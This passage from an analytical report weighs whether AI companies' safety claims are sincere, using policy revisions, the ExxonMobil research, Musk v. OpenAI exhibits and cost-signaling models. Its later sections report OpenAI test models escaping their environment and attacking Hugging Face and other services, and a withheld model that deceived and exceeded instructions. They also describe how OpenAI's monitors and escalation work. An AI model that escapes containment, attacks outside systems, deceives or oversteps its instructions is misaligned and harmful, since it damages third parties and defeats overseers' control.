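Of the 86 material changes, Anthropic fully announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. Its account ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count but contained only three separate items. Anthropic explained at length the removal of its promise to pause, so Zhu counted that change as announced. In one of the unannounced changes, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone.

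Anthropic also removed the list of capabilities to watch without comment. The list's only entry was helping with sophisticated cyberattacks, and in version 2.2 Anthropic had said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with that capability. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had dropped cyber operations, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation. They suggested that Anthropic might no longer expect these risks to be catastrophic.

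Less than two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. If Anthropic had been planning in February to use the danger of cyberattacks as a pretext for selling restricted access, it would have had little reason to delete the passage that best supported doing so, so the deletion is some evidence against such a plan. The deletion also meant that Anthropic's framework no longer specifically covered one of the company's most important safety decisions of the year.

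Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, though it would have let readers find every deletion. In the changelog, Anthropic only describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. It returned to redlines for the four smaller revisions that followed, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Zhu checked the first of these, version 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not fully identify two of them.

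### OpenAI's mission statement

Shorter texts contain too few commitments for a meaningful rate, but their old and new wording can still be compared. In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), its filing for 2024, omits "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The form requires only a brief description of the mission, and OpenAI did not explain the change there.

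Sam Altman signed the form on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI restructured its main business as a for-profit company. Fortune reported concerns that OpenAI would emphasize safety less now that its board included investors who directly shared in its profits. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of nonprofits, noticed the missing word and wrote about it for The Fletcher School. He linked the omission to the company's growing focus on profit and noted that several lawsuits accused OpenAI of harm, including wrongful death.

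The restructuring makes it easy to see why OpenAI dropped the financial clause, because a company with profit-seeking investors can hardly call itself unconstrained by financial return. Its reason for dropping "safely" is less clear. The new sentence is almost identical to one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also discusses safety at length, so OpenAI may have copied a familiar slogan into the form without thinking about the missing word. Lawyers may also have preferred a mission that did not promise safety while the company was defending itself in court. The change is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had become less concerned about danger.

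### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January, OpenAI replaced this with a general rule that customers must not use its services to harm themselves or others. The new rule still gave developing or using weapons as an example of forbidden conduct but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. After the change, military customers could use OpenAI's models for tasks such as office work or computer security.

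OpenAI first described the rewrite as making the policies clearer and easier to read. After journalists noticed the missing words, it gave the more substantial reason that some national security uses fitted its mission. It mentioned its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used software. Anna Makanju, then its vice-president of global affairs, said that many people had thought the old ban would rule out such uses.

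The change was silent by Zhu's test, because the original account did not tell readers that OpenAI was lifting a ban. The later explanation was more informative and may well have been true, since the DARPA project had begun in 2023. In it, OpenAI said that it now wanted to allow some military uses, but did not say it had learned that they were less dangerous than it had believed. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to improve defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. These agreements came too late to prove why OpenAI changed the policy, but the old wording would have been an obstacle to both.

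### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. In its place, it promised human oversight and testing, and said it would act in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

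Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead, and said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. They did not directly discuss the weapons pledge, so readers had to compare the two versions to discover its removal.

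Hassabis and Manyika thus appealed to national advantage and offered no new evidence that AI weapons had become safer or easier to control. Two of Google's rivals had already moved toward defense work in November 2024, when Meta opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and Anthropic agreed to supply them with its models through the data company Palantir. Google's new policy allowed it to compete for similar work. The threat from foreign rivals may also have seemed greater in 2025 than in 2018, and that would be a sincere reason to change the policy. But Google had made the original pledge under pressure from its own staff, so the pledge may never have reflected a settled judgment about risk that later evidence could overturn.

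### Legal duties to explain a revision

California is one of two jurisdictions that now regulate how companies revise their safety frameworks. According to Zhu, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues add that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

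In the European Union, a company can sign a code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to Zhu, companies that sign must review their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

Neither set of rules requires companies to identify every commitment they have changed. A company can justify a revision in general terms, for example by saying that its requirements have become less prescriptive, without saying which commitments it has weakened. Zhu found a strict silent rate of 60% in three revisions made before the California law took effect and 67% in five made afterwards. The samples are too small to show whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

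Zhu proposes that companies should have to list each material change and its direction. A redline would technically satisfy this duty, though Zhu acknowledges that a company could mark hundreds of trivial edits and leave readers to find the important ones. A list would help outsiders see what had changed, but the company would still choose which reason to give. A legal duty would also make it less informative that a company gave a reason at all, because sincere and insincere companies would both have to give one.

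These duties apply to safety frameworks, so they would not have required OpenAI to explain the changes to its mission statement or military policy, or Google to explain why it removed its weapons pledge. For such texts, outsiders depend on people who keep old copies. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower that records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu used trackers only to find possible versions, then confirmed them against the companies' own pages or the Internet Archive.

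Saved copies matter because companies sometimes change a policy without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only corrected details such as spelling or links, but Meta's replacement in March 2025 contained two material changes. One narrowed the framework to exclude models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check it against the old texts. Zhu published the collected files with a digital fingerprint for each, so readers can detect any later changes to them.

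## Comparison of public statements with private records and other audiences

A company can list every change to a policy without disclosing its main reason for making them. Emails, diaries and internal reports sometimes show the reasons people gave in private. Researchers can also compare what a company tells different audiences, because investors, legislators and customers want to hear different things. Few internal documents from AI companies are public, so the best example of the method comes from the oil industry.

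### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger. The documents included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times written like opinion articles. For each document, Supran and Oreskes recorded whether the writers accepted or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, and that it was serious, along with any doubts that it could be solved. One of them coded every document, and both independently coded a sample of 36 documents. They agreed 89% of the time on a document's overall position on whether climate change was real and human-caused.

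The researchers excused some doubts from the early years, when scientists had good reason to be unsure. They accepted doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the climate was warming, and doubts expressed up to 1995 about whether humans were a cause, because the UN's climate panel first reached those conclusions in those years.

| Type of document | Number | Number with a position | Share accepting human-caused climate change |
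|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% |

In 1982, Exxon staff estimated in an internal briefing that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the world by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. In 1997, Mobil told newspaper readers that climate science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Of the advertisements that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt.

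The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, only three of the 18 internal documents simply accepted human-caused warming, while 11 combined acceptance with doubt and four expressed only doubt. The contrast with the advertisements remains, because 14 of the 18 documents at least partly accepted human-caused warming, compared with five of the 26 advertisements. The advertisements mostly presented the public with the uncertainty, which Exxon's staff discussed together with the evidence.

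ExxonMobil's vice president for research, Vijay Swarup, published an objection in the same journal in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that the researchers had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's internal documents, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also complained that they had studied a tiny share of the advertisements, selected by the campaign group Greenpeace.

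In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that the relevant sample had to be small because at most 4% of the companies' advertisements in the newspaper took a position on climate change. For their *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), they searched the newspaper's archive, checked 1,448 documents, and found 39 advertisements from 1989 to 2004 that took a position. Of these, 72% expressed doubt, which was lower than their original 81% but showed the same pattern.

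The complaint about separate companies was more serious, because a company can't be accused of hiding what only its competitor knew. Supran and Oreskes replied by citing a 1983 internal report in which Mobil's staff described the possible warming and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They also cited a 2000 advertisement in which the merged company called climate models unreliable.

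Both sides had financial ties. ExxonMobil paid for a critical review that Swarup cited, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the original study. In Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil’s Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*, a company spokesman objected that this fund was also helping finance climate lawsuits. Inside Climate News, which had published many of the internal documents, received money from another Rockefeller charity. But the documents are public, so anyone who distrusts the researchers can code them again.

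### Applying the method to AI companies

Researchers studying ExxonMobil could compare the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that most of the company's own forecasts were accurate and at least as good as those of independent scientists. Researchers cannot yet check most of AI companies' forecasts of disaster this way.

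Another difference is that ExxonMobil played down a danger in public, whereas AI companies that withhold models often emphasize one. An equivalent deception would be for an AI company to tell the public that a model was too dangerous to release while its executives wrote to one another about protecting sales.

A discrepancy of this kind would be more informative than a match. Suppose private records match a company's public reason with probability 0.9 if the company is updating on evidence, and 0.6 if it is reframing. The second figure is high because executives may sincerely believe a convenient argument, or may write their emails carefully in case a court sees them. The likelihood ratio for a match is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 in favor of updating, while for a mismatch it is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 in favor of reframing.

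### Sutskever's email and OpenAI's founding promises

The most useful private record about openness in AI is an email Ilya Sutskever sent on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced its founding. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had written to Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and had linked to a blog post that argued this at length. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record.

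Sutskever replied that the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system suddenly becomes far more capable. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computing power build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as its technology advanced. He wrote that the company's name meant everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup."

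OpenAI's founders therefore had a safety argument for secrecy more than two years before the Charter, and even longer before the API. Sutskever was also writing to colleagues who already knew about the company's finances, so he did not need to give them an excuse for secrecy.

The same email weakens OpenAI's public explanation for its early openness. In its founding announcement, OpenAI presented publication as part of creating value for everyone, but Sutskever privately gave hiring as the reason to keep sharing. Shevlane's dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, explains why openness would help with hiring. Publishing at a major conference gives researchers status and evidence of their skill, and some companies consider publications when they promote people. Recruits to a laboratory that forbade publication would have had to give up these career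 benefits.

Other founding-era messages, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, point to both motives. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The next month, Musk wrote of the founding announcement that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He was choosing words for the researchers he wanted to hire, not saying that the ideals in the announcement were false.

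Musk also told Altman and Greg Brockman, who had planned to raise $100 million, to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He wrote that the figure was real and that he would cover whatever others did not. OpenAI (2024), in a post about its dispute with Musk, reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors.

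The founders disclosed some of their doubts about openness. In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired magazine asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach for the moment but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved it. OpenAI gave a similar warning in its April 2018 Charter. The private and public reasons for future secrecy thus agreed fairly well, but those for being open at the start differed more.

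### The documents and verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Many of these messages became public because Musk sued OpenAI. He argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the company's founding purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury in closing arguments that they had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

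Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Emails from the time support him on the need for money. In a July 2017 message that OpenAI has published, Sutskever wrote that the organization would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought the hardware for human-level AI might still cost less than $10 billion, but this was far more than the non-profit had raised.

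Brockman's private journal was more damaging. In *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, Atkins (2026) reported that he wrote the title's question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. In another entry, from November 2017, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Local News Matters reported that Molo questioned Brockman about the journal and his $30 billion fortune.

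Brockman's 2017 journal is good evidence that he thought about his own wealth while helping to decide OpenAI's structure. He and two others later wrote the announcement that OpenAI would offer GPT-3 through an API. But the journal cannot show why OpenAI withheld a model in 2020. OpenAI had also listed revenue first among its public reasons for the API, so it had already admitted that the company had a financial motive, though not that its executives had a personal one.

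Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each published the passages that helped them. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) sets quotations from Musk's court filing beside longer extracts from the same notes. Musk's side had quoted his wish for OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full sentence, from September 2017, Musk was asking how to move from a non-profit to a B-corp or an ordinary company. He added that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". OpenAI also argued that Brockman considered whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment and rejected it because he did not want to lie.

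OpenAI was selective too. Its 2024 post quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had accepted less openness, but the quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment. OpenAI did release the complete sentence in the emails, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted it. Still, someone who read only the post would have learned that OpenAI planned to share less, but not why it was sharing so much.

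The lawsuit was about money, control and promises to Musk, so the lawyers looked for documents on those subjects. They had less reason to publish a long technical discussion of how people might misuse GPT-2. Anyone who counted motives in the exhibits would therefore overestimate how often OpenAI's founders thought about money. Supran and Oreskes had a similar problem, but they used internal documents that ExxonMobil had offered in its defense as well as those that journalists had found.

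On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original purpose, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), so the verdict did not settle who was right about OpenAI's motives. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk planned to appeal.

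In January the judge had also refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial, and cited Brockman's journal in her opinion. That decision meant only that the two sides disagreed about facts a jury should consider, not that she believed Musk.

### Interviews with researchers

Researchers can ask employees for their reasons without waiting for a lawsuit. Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community about the staged release of GPT-2, the GPT-3 API and new ethics rules at conferences. He studied how concern about risk becomes part of how researchers share their work. He did not assess whether the risks justified the restrictions, and he looked for explanations beyond the obvious one that laboratories were responding to danger.

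Shevlane argues that existing institutions limited what cautious researchers could do. AI researchers expected one another to publish code and models so that others could check their results, and those who wanted restrictions met resistance. A laboratory that changed its release method might therefore have been responding to colleagues' objections as well as to new evidence of risk or a business opportunity. Shevlane's interviews are also valuable because he began them in the year of GPT-2's release, before people's memories of it had years to change.

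For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who had left them. They asked participants whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release.

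| Expected reason | Effect on release | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | Keep internal | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Keep internal | 10 |
| Security, or preventing others from copying the abilities | Keep internal | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |

Participants mentioned competition twice as often as security as a reason to withhold a model. One participant counted under security also had a commercial concern, "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Participants most often cited financial pressure as the reason to expect a release. One start-up founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" because companies need to raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue.

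Participants, speaking anonymously, gave commercial reasons more weight than most companies do in public. But they were predicting companies' choices about a future kind of model, and most did not work at those companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, so those who agreed may have had unusually strong views. The counts also show how many people mentioned a reason, not how important they thought it was.

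### Staff fears about unreleased models

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provided evidence closer to an actual decision, drawn from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because tests had shown the models were hard to contain or control. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models.

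Employees' private worries support a company's public reason if they concern the same danger. They are stronger evidence if the employees recorded them before the company announced its decision and stood to lose something if the model was restricted. An engineer who argues internally against launching her own project is more convincing than a marketing manager who repeats the press release. The fears that Mills reported partly meet this standard. Employees were worried about losing control of the models, a danger both companies also discuss publicly, and many employees presumably benefit when their company sells more.

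The people Mills interviewed knew they were talking to a journalist, so their statements were not private like Sutskever's email. Some may have wanted to press their executives to slow down. A report that a company's secret models are too powerful to release also makes the company look impressive, although an investor might worry more about products that never reach customers.

Employees with direct knowledge also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. This suggests that staff sincerely believe in the danger, but that their belief doesn't necessarily determine what the company does. Researchers should therefore treat the company's private view as several views. If the staff are afraid and the executives are not, a restrictive decision may be a concession to the staff, and a release may go ahead despite their fears.

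In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Anthropic thereby conceded that withholding a model addresses only some of the dangers its employees fear. If a model is hard to control, the company's own use of it is also a risk.

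### Cheap talk with two audiences

Leaked documents and candid interviews are rare, but companies constantly speak to more than one audience in public. Economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modeled this situation in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). In their model, a speaker knows a fact that two listeners do not, and what he says affects him only through how they respond. Each listener does whatever is best for himself given what he believes. The speaker may be more honest in public than with either listener alone.

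Suppose a company knows whether its new model is powerful or ordinary. Investors will pay more if they believe it is powerful, but legislators will impose restrictions if they believe the same. The investors' belief is worth 10 to the company if the model is powerful, but only 4 if it is ordinary, because customers soon discover the truth. The restrictions cost the company 6 in either case.

| The model is in fact | Gain from investors if the company calls it powerful | Cost of restrictions | Total |
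|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The company would always call the model powerful when speaking only to investors and ordinary when speaking only to legislators, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, it gains from calling the model powerful only when this is true, so both audiences can believe the claim. Farrell and Gibbons called this mutual discipline.

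The result depends on how much a company expects to lose from restrictions. If legislators are unlikely to act and the expected loss falls to 2, a company with an ordinary model gains 4 − 2 = 2 by exaggerating, so its claim is no longer credible. If the restrictions would hurt the company's competitors more than the company itself, it may even benefit from them. Both audiences then reward the same claim, and neither deters exaggeration.

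A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons called subversion. A company might tell a regulator in confidence about a weakness in its safeguards but say nothing in public because hackers and investors would hear. Public silence about a danger is therefore weak evidence that a company has also hidden it from the government.

The model applies best when both audiences hear the same message. Zuckerberg gave investors and the public much the same account of open models, including that openness suited Meta's business. OpenAI was less consistent about competition. Sutskever cited it to journalists, but the company left it out of its comment to the US government. An official could have compared the two statements, since both were public, but an audience can discipline a speaker only if it notices what the speaker tells others.

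### Investors, legislators and the public

The legal risk of making a false statement depends partly on the audience. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the offering documents contain a false statement or omit something important, and the company may be liable even for an honest mistake. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an executive did not believe a forecast about AI. A blog post for the general public carries less legal risk than offering documents or statements to Congress, at least until investors rely on it.

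Liability makes offering documents more reliable about facts such as revenue, ownership and voting rights, but it also makes their warnings less informative. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because a company is more likely to be sued for omitting a risk than for including one. If a company warns investors that its models could cause serious harm, we learn that its lawyers thought the harm was possible, but we learn little about whether executives would give up a launch to prevent it.

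On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing, a trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic shares elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic thus told investors, in a document for which it is legally responsible, that they would have almost no power to make it release a model. This agrees with what its spokesperson told Mills about holding back at a cost.

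The same structure would suit founders who only wanted to keep control, and Fortune compared it with arrangements used by Zuckerberg and Musk. It lets Anthropic's leaders put safety before profit, but it doesn't show that they will. If they launched a dangerous model, they could not easily blame ordinary shareholders for forcing them to do it.

Lobbying is hard to compare with public statements because US companies must report how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took. A company that publicly asks for regulation could file almost the same report whether it privately supported or opposed it. Researchers need the company's letters and position papers, which they sometimes get through freedom of information requests.

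In 2023 Time magazine obtained from the European Commission a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. A high-risk label would have brought strict legal duties under the AI Act. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The two positions are compatible, because he was asking for rules on more capable systems than GPT-3. But OpenAI emphasized danger when it discussed rules that did not yet exist and played it down when a specific law would have applied to its product.

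In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote public letters about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept some regulation, but it also used its influence to make that regulation lighter.

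Dario Amodei went further in November 2026, in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside tests for the leading laboratories, with evaluators working inside them. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei did not support a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules or regulators that serve the industry they are supposed to control.

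The charge is plausible because large companies can afford rules that small ones can't. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% at one with $100 million. Such rules could protect Anthropic from new competitors, and legislators' attention would then help the company instead of being the drawback that keeps a speaker honest in Farrell and Gibbons's model.

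The answer to the charge is that Amodei's plan applies to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and would exempt most small companies. A compulsory wait hurts the leading company most, because its competitors can use the time to catch up. The power to block training could also stop Anthropic's next model. A company that wanted only to burden newcomers would have done better to propose expensive paperwork without these measures.

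Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. Competitors might agree because they see the same danger, or because they would all benefit from rules that made it harder for new companies to compete. The details of a bill would help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic kept supporting it after legislators exempted newcomers but left the delay and the blocking power in place, regulatory capture would be a much less plausible explanation.

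## Comparison of stated reasons with costs and conduct

Dario Amodei could propose a compulsory wait in an essay without delaying any of Anthropic's own models. Cancelling a launch means giving up sales, time or computing power, so it may be stronger evidence of what a company believes.

### The separating condition

Suppose two companies each consider delaying a launch on safety grounds. The sincere one believes its model is dangerous. The insincere one doesn't, and only wants to look careful. A delay distinguishes them if:

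benefit to the insincere company < cost of the delay < benefit to the sincere company

The economist Michael Spence used similar reasoning in 1973 to explain why employers might trust a degree, which able students can earn with less effort than other students.

Suppose an eight-week delay would cost either company $60 million in sales and improve its reputation by an amount worth $30 million. The sincere company also believes that launching now carries a 1% chance of a disaster it would pay $10 billion to avoid, so safety adds $100 million to the value of waiting. Its total benefit of $130 million exceeds the lost sales, so it waits. The insincere company would gain only $30 million from waiting, so it launches.

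Publicity can lead both companies to wait. If news coverage of the delay attracts customers and investors worth another $40 million, the insincere company gains $70 million, which is more than the delay costs. Both companies also wait if the launch would have been late anyway. If a shortage of processors would have held it up for six of the eight weeks, waiting for safety costs only two weeks of sales, or $15 million, which is less than the better reputation is worth.

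Even the sincere company would launch if the delay cost $150 million, so a company that refuses to wait may still believe in the danger. Paying the cost shows only that a company believes in a danger, and that belief may be wrong. Outsiders seldom know these amounts, but they can ask what else a company gained from an act and how much of the cost it would have paid anyway.

### Astra and the August pause

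In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped some research work and paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

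On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

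The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had already published, required safeguards during the development of a critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI therefore did not invent the rule in August to explain a delay it wanted for other reasons. The pause was also less voluntary than it looked, because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra might have reached the "critical" threshold. It had rated its previous models "high", one level lower, and a company determined to avoid delay could have used the uncertainty to give Astra the same rating.

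The critical rating was also commercially useful because it signaled to customers that Astra was more capable than anything OpenAI had sold before. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that OpenAI later marketed Astra as a leading model for cybersecurity.

OpenAI did not publish the total cost of the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research from the new security requirements. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate does not include the research OpenAI put off.

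OpenAI would have needed part of this delay whatever it thought about more distant dangers, because its models had just broken into other people's computers and it had to repair its test environment. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the training pause had followed that attack and had given the company time to secure its systems. The two-week pause is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the decision to keep OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on hold until 28 August.

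We also can't measure how long OpenAI delayed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the release date was already unclear. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. By then, OpenAI had confirmed the critical rating, but it considered its safeguards sufficient and at first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had always intended to launch in September, it lost few sales because of the warning.

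### The price of monitoring

OpenAI's new monitoring is a continuing cost. The company estimated that it added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

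OpenAI estimated that monitoring used a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, not a fifth of the company's total. If the monitored work accounted for 30% of the total, for example, monitoring would take another 6%. The Next Web did not make this distinction when it argued that nobody would use a fifth of their computing power to watch a problem they considered solved, and that the figure was a more honest measure of the remaining risk than any launch claim. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's estimate.

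Even an insincere company might have paid for monitoring. Fifteen state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the July attack, and another attack could lead to lawsuits and the loss of customers. The spending on monitoring is good evidence that OpenAI thought its models might misbehave again, but weaker evidence about whether it was more worried about the public or its own liability.

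### Rival explanations of the August pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share offerings. Several senior safety staff had also left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and said even more researchers would have left without it. Even an insincere company would want to keep its staff, so this benefit makes the pause less useful for distinguishing sincere companies from insincere ones.

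The pause risked putting OpenAI behind its closest rival, Anthropic, which had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But OpenAI could use the contrast to present itself as the more careful company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She cared about whether laboratories took enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they waited for a fixed period.

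### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a clearer sacrifice on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

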